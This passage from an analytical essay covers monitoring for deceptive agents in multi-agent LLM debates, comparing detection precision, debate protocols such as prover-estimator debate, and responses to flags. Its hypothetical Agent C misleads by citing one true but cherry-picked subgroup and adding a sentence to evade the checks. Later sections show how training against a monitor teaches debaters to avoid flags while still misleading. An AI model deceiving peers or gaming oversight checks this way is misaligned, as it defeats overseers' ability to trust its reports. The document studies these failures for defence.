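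Results for Ju and colleagues' monitor are most naturally counted per debate rather than per agent. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 debates and a persuader like P-RL takes part in 50 of them. At a detection rate of 58.7%, the monitor would name the persuader in about 29. It would also accuse someone in 20.5% of the 950 honest debates, or about 195. Only 13% of these accusations would be correct, or 12% if every miss in the attacked debates was an accusation against an honest agent. Against the persuader based on Amayuelas and colleagues' method, which the monitor named in 27.1% of debates, precision would be at most 6.5%.

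The two false positive rates are not directly comparable, because SentinelNet's 8–13% is a share of honest agents and the monitor's 20.5% is a share of honest debates. If a detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each honest agent, independently of the others, it will flag at least one in 57% of debates among eight honest agents. The monitor can flag only one of four agents per debate, so its 20.5% corresponds to about 5% of honest agents. The monitor raises fewer false alarms on either scale, but it also misses more hostile agents, and the two tests used different attacks and questions.

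The harm from low precision depends on what the operator does with a flag. An accusation raises the chance that a debate was attacked from 5% to about 13%. That is far too low to justify removing the accused agent, since most of the agents removed would be honest, but it is high enough to justify a review. A reviewer who read only the accused debates would read about 224 instead of 1,000 and find at least 29 of the 50 attacks.

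## Misleading arguments that pass and honest ones that are flagged

That reviewer would still miss up to 21 attacks, because the monitor never flagged them. Agents C and D show how checks can miss attacks and raise false flags even when they all work as intended.

### Agents C and D under the three checks

Suppose again that Agent C has been told to mislead the group. Its confidence is still 0.70, and its accurate figure of 1.1 days for one subgroup is enough on its own to justify that, so the check for unsupported confidence does not flag it.

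The check for dismissed evidence would catch Agent C if it ignored Agent B's three facts, but Agent C can avoid this by adding one sentence: "With only 200 patients, the overall means and interval could miss a benefit that only some of them get." This sentence is also true, and it gives a reason to discount all three facts, so a program would count them as answered. The argument isn't circular either, because the subgroup figure doesn't depend on the claim that the drug works.

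Agent D is honest and right, but it does worse on the checks. Its blunt message has a gap of 0.40 when the confidence check counts only the agent's own words, so the check flags it at any limit below 0.40. The check for dismissed evidence also flags Agent D if it has read Agent C's figure and not responded to it. Only the check for circular argument clears Agent D, because it gives no reasons that could be circular.

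Stricter settings would make this worse. With a limit of 0.1, the confidence check would flag Agent D and many other terse, honest agents, while Agent C would still pass because its gap is zero.

### Finding what an agent left out

Agent C's figure is misleading because the trial report offered twelve subgroups to choose from. If the drug did nothing and the researchers tested each subgroup at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one would show a significant difference by luck is

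1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

This treats the subgroups as independent. Real ones overlap, which usually lowers the figure somewhat.

To catch Agent C, a monitor would need to know how many subgroups the report covers, what the others showed, and whether the researchers chose this one before they saw the data. It could then compare a reader who knows only what the agent cited with one who knows everything the agent had read:

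P(claim | what the agent cited) − P(claim | what the agent had read)

If a careful reader of the full report would be only 5% sure of a benefit, the difference for Agent C is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The difference would be zero for an honest agent that had seen only the page about that subgroup, so the monitor also needs a record of what each agent read. To work out the second probability, the monitor again has to do the judge's job.

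Researchers who study misleading news face the same difficulty. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of news previews that mislead by omission, uses the full story to establish what a preview left out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares articles with outside reports and lists eight kinds of omission, including leaving out comparative data, as Agent C does. The method in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact and reasons from it. A monitor could use this method to guess that the trial had other subgroups, but it couldn't learn their results from the transcript.

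*RCMN* (2026) reports that models without such outside information, given only a claim and its context, could often work out how readers would interpret a message and what its author wanted. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when the answer depended on something the author had omitted. A monitor with only the transcript might therefore suspect Agent C without being able to identify the fault.

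Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested a check that doesn't need the missing facts. They showed 14 models sets of truthful social-media posts that together suggested a rumour. One set placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Groups of five agents deciding by majority vote still accepted 59.6–75.0%, and a judge that could reread the posts accepted 57.7–69.5%.

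Hu and colleagues' monitor uses GPT-4.1-mini to classify whether each post would establish the claim if accurate, or would only make it plausible. It raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them establishes. It flagged 91.1% of 158 misleading sets and 4.4% of 158 ordinary sets about the same events, but the ordinary sets were easy to tell apart because their posts hardly promoted the claims. For a harder test, Hu and colleagues assembled 80 sets in the same persuasive way around claims that were not rumours. The monitor found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of these sets, so it could raise an alarm for as many as 61%.

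This check would probably flag Agent C, since one subgroup's result makes a benefit plausible but doesn't prove it. But because the check requires a single statement that proves the claim, it would also flag an honest agent whose conclusion follows only from two facts together.

Hu and colleagues also considered whether misleading posts could be recognised by how differently they shift a model's belief. In artificial cases where the posts did prove the claim, 81–100% of the sets of posts still exceeded the threshold for suspicion. Good evidence also shifts a model's belief, so a monitor can't treat a statement's influence as a sign that it misleads.

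A monitor that follows one agent over many messages might notice a bias that isn't visible in any single message. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this with a formal model in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any that is clearly wrong. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. In the model, a debater can hint at such a conclusion by shifting each probability slightly. This has almost no effect on its chance of winning, and the hints add up over the series.

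Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W reports, as well as the error in a single report. Random errors tend to cancel in an average but a steady lean doesn't, so the threshold can shrink in proportion to 1/√W. Over 100 reports, it is a tenth of the threshold for a single report. Their proofs show that leans below 1/(16d), where d is a constant of the problem, barely affect the outcome even without this check, and that the check catches leans of at least 1/(d√W). It is therefore guaranteed to catch some of those small leans only when W is greater than 256.

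The judge has to do the extra checking and be able to estimate the true probabilities. Debates among language models often last only three rounds, so an operator would have to follow an agent across many debates. But an advocate assigned a side would still appear biased, even with no hidden aim.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Agent B could expose Agent C if it has read the whole trial report. But with some arguments, even an opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020) call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. They ran debates with human debaters and judges and found that, on physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

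RSA-2048, a number far too large to factor in practice, illustrates the problem. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, it could factor the number. It can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

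Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks 20 at random, the judge finds the false step 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees only correct steps, as in a sound argument.

An obfuscated argument needn't contain a loop, and it doesn't dismiss a specific contrary fact because the opponent has none to offer. The confidence check might flag it for its length. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is 74%, so a debater that claims to be 98% sure has a gap of 0.24. But an honest argument of the same length has the same gap. Barnes and Christiano show two honest physics arguments that already had around 30 steps when the debaters had written out less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the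 honest debater.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until the debate reaches one that a person can judge. If the prover got the direction right, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

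Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same thing one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover can't gain much from errors this small, so the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

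An honest prover is sure to do well only if it can answer every smaller question correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts are unlikely to change the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number.

If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the studies support it. That is about a quarter of them, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one mistake is enough to overturn the claim, and ρ is 50. One mistake also breaks a chain of 30 steps that must all be true, so its ρ is 30.

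The protection against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, but the protocol provides it by rejecting unstable arguments whether or not they are true. The long, honest arguments in the physics debates would probably lose unless the debaters found more stable versions. The protection holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts at each step. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by how that preprint defined stability.

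*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent a simpler task. The opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or choose one part to debate further. If the prover claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A random choice finds a false claim about a quarter of the time, and ten independent choices find at least one about 94% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that, for each question separately, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol that uses human judgements only as answers to individual questions can handle such problems with substantially fewer checks.

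Both protocols assume that the participants agree on how the answers to the parts settle the main claim, for example by following the majority of studies. Agent C makes its error in that step, because its subgroup figure is true but doesn't show that the drug works. Li and colleagues mention that an AI researcher might make the same error by calculating hundreds of subgroup results and reporting the most surprising one. Their proofs assume that a person can easily recognise a bad rule for combining the parts.

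### An opponent or a separate monitor

Supporters of judged debate would rely on the opponent to find faults. Their best argument is that an opponent knows the subject about as well as the debater it faces and gains by exposing a mistake. In the drug-trial debate, Agent B can defeat Agent C with one sentence about the other eleven subgroups, while a monitor would first have to obtain the report and understand it.

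Barnes and Christiano designed two rules that would help an opponent do this. Their debaters normally had to attack one of the other side's claims, which was useless when every claim was true and only the overall impression was false. The first rule let debaters argue instead about which answer the claims so far really favoured. The second let an opponent question a saved copy of a debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. Agent B could ask such a copy how many subgroups it had looked at.

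The best evidence for this side comes from experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but only when each debater had an opponent. This advantage depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw in an argument, which obfuscated arguments prevent. An opponent also has a reason to raise objections it knows are weak, so the judge can't treat its accusations as reliable. Debates among peers have no assigned opponent.

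The case for a separate monitor is that it gains nothing from either side winning and works even if every participant agrees. Barnes and Christiano concede that a complicated debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check most of an argument's steps. In that case, both debaters could write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

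The study by Hu and colleagues is good evidence for this side. Neither agreement among five agents nor a judge that reread the posts prevented most of the false conclusions. Four models made the right decision about a claim 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more often when the researchers gave them the monitor's assessment. But no agent had the job of arguing against the rumour, so the experiment doesn't show whether an opponent would have done better.

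These results come from different tasks, so they can't settle the dispute. An opponent seems better placed to catch omissions when it has read the same sources as the debater. In a debate among peers, an operator can't count on anyone looking for faults, so a monitor that catches some of them is better than nothing. A monitor can also flag a message and leave an opponent to explain what is wrong with it.

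### What can mislead a monitor

A monitor that lacks the knowledge to judge whether a claim is supported may rely on what looks like evidence. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) examines fact-checking systems that look up documents before giving a verdict. The models often relied on details such as numbers or names and overlooked the wider context. A misleading document could also outweigh several supporting ones. Agent C's "1.1 days" is such a detail.

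Monitors can also share the debaters' errors. Suppose that a misleading argument has a 30% chance of fooling each honest agent and the same chance of fooling the monitor. It fools both an agent and the monitor 9% of the time if their errors are independent, and 30% of the time if the monitor is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes. The actual rate is probably in between, since the monitor in *Persuasion from Within* could often name a persuader that had misled copies of its own model.

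Fluent or lengthy text can also help a misleading argument pass. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models try to talk one another out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Some persuaders were reasoning models, which write out steps before answering. Showing the target these steps raised the persuaders' success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. Targets that reasoned before answering were misled less often, by up to 10 points.

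To find out why visible reasoning was so persuasive, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with filler, random text or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original.

| Text added to the persuader's message | Targets persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| Random text | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

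Most of the gain therefore didn't require any reasoning. The content still had some effect. Reasoning borrowed from another model made the message less persuasive than no reasoning, perhaps because it contradicted the rest of the message. The correct answer was always option A and the persuader's answer was always option D, so the targets' bias toward certain positions may have affected the rates. A test with the positions reversed gave different rates but the same pattern across models.

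The targets in this experiment were participants, and a monitor told to look for faults may be harder to impress. Zhao and colleagues found that targets were harder to mislead when told to examine the logic and evidence and to identify unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. They warn that the same instruction can stop a model from accepting a good correction and that a persuader could adapt to it. These results, along with the judges' choice of forceful falsehoods in Agarwal and Khanna's debates, suggest testing a monitor on pairs of messages that make the same argument at different lengths and in different tones.

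A monitor that questions its suspects, as AgentXposed does, may also face conversational pressure that a monitor avoids if it only reads a finished transcript. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed 16 models to abandon well-established claims, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering any specific evidence against them. In some conversations, models gave up or suspended such claims, although some newer models held out longer. Sokol and colleagues were looking for conversations in which the pressure worked, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

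### Training debaters to avoid flags

An operator who trusts a monitor may want to train debaters against it by lowering their reward whenever it flags them. Suppose a debater must defend a wrong answer and can choose between two styles. Forceful circular arguments win 50% of debates and are flagged in 90%. A single true but selective fact wins 45% and is flagged in 5%. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the forceful style has the higher average reward, 0.50 against 0.45. If each flag subtracts 0.5, the selective fact has the higher average, 0.45 − 0.025 = 0.425 against 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05.

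Training would then turn a debater like Agent A into one like Agent C. The flag rate would fall from 90% to 5%, but the wrong answer would still win 45% of debates. Because the debater is still rewarded for winning, it has no incentive to stop misleading the judge. Training would also change honest debaters. Agent D might learn to add a few stock sentences that satisfy the checks without giving the group any new evidence.

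*Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect the interests of the people they act for and measured how well the agents' stated reasons matched the evidence. Among correct decisions, the score rose from 0.76–0.81 to 0.94–0.99. The agents learned to choose better evidence and to connect it more closely to their decisions. But they also gave fewer reasons, and part of the improvement came from leaving out weakly grounded claims instead of finding grounds for them. Leaving out a weak claim is often sensible, but in a debate it can also remove the sentence that would have shown a monitor where the argument was weak.

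An operator can test for this on questions with known answers. If flags become rarer during training but judges are misled just as often, the debaters have probably learned to avoid the monitor. Keeping one check out of training and using it only for testing would also help, although a debater that learned to select its facts like Agent C would pass all three checks.

### What to do after a flag

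How sure an operator should be before acting on a flag depends on the action. If acting on a correct flag brings a benefit b and acting on a wrong one costs c, acting is worthwhile when the flag's precision p satisfies

p > c / (b + c)

The benefits and costs in this table are invented.

| Response | Benefit if the flag is right | Cost if it is wrong | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | 4 | 0.1 | 2% |
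| Call a person | 8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Halve the agent's weight | 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| Remove the agent | 10 | 5 | 33% |

About 13% of the monitor's accusations in the earlier calculation were correct. On these figures, that is enough to justify a question or a review, but not halving an agent's weight or removal. Halving the weight needs the same precision as removal, despite being milder, if it halves both the benefit and the harm.

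Asking for evidence takes little effort, and an honest answer from Agent D would also help the group. The question has to be specific, such as how many subgroups the trial report covers, because Agent C would answer a general request by repeating its true figure. Asking also gives a hostile agent another chance to persuade its peers, so the operator may want to check the reply before the other agents read it.

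Even a small reduction in one agent's weight can change the result. The drug-trial vote is tied, so lowering Agent D's weight alone by any amount makes the wrong answer win. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) discusses a similar problem in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. It warns that a weak suspicion can be worse than none if it creates false confidence, and describes a policy under which agents follow a suspicion only when the signal is sharp. This is a design principle rather than a measured result, but the tied vote shows why it is sensible.

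Removing Agent D would also make the wrong answer win by two votes to one, and the group would lose the chance to hear Agent D's reasons. Removing a hostile agent may not undo the harm either. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports that honest agents may keep passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left. It recommends distinguishing first-hand evidence from repetition and checking whether sources are independent. If Agent A has already adopted the subgroup figure, the operator would also have to find Agent A's message and tell the group about the other subgroups.

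If a flag sends the case to a human reviewer, the vote does not change until the reviewer has looked at it, so a wrong flag mainly wastes the reviewer's time. If each of the 224 flagged debates in the earlier example took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 37 hours. That is 77 minutes for each attack found, if the reviewer recognised all 29. For Agent C, the reviewer would also need the trial report.
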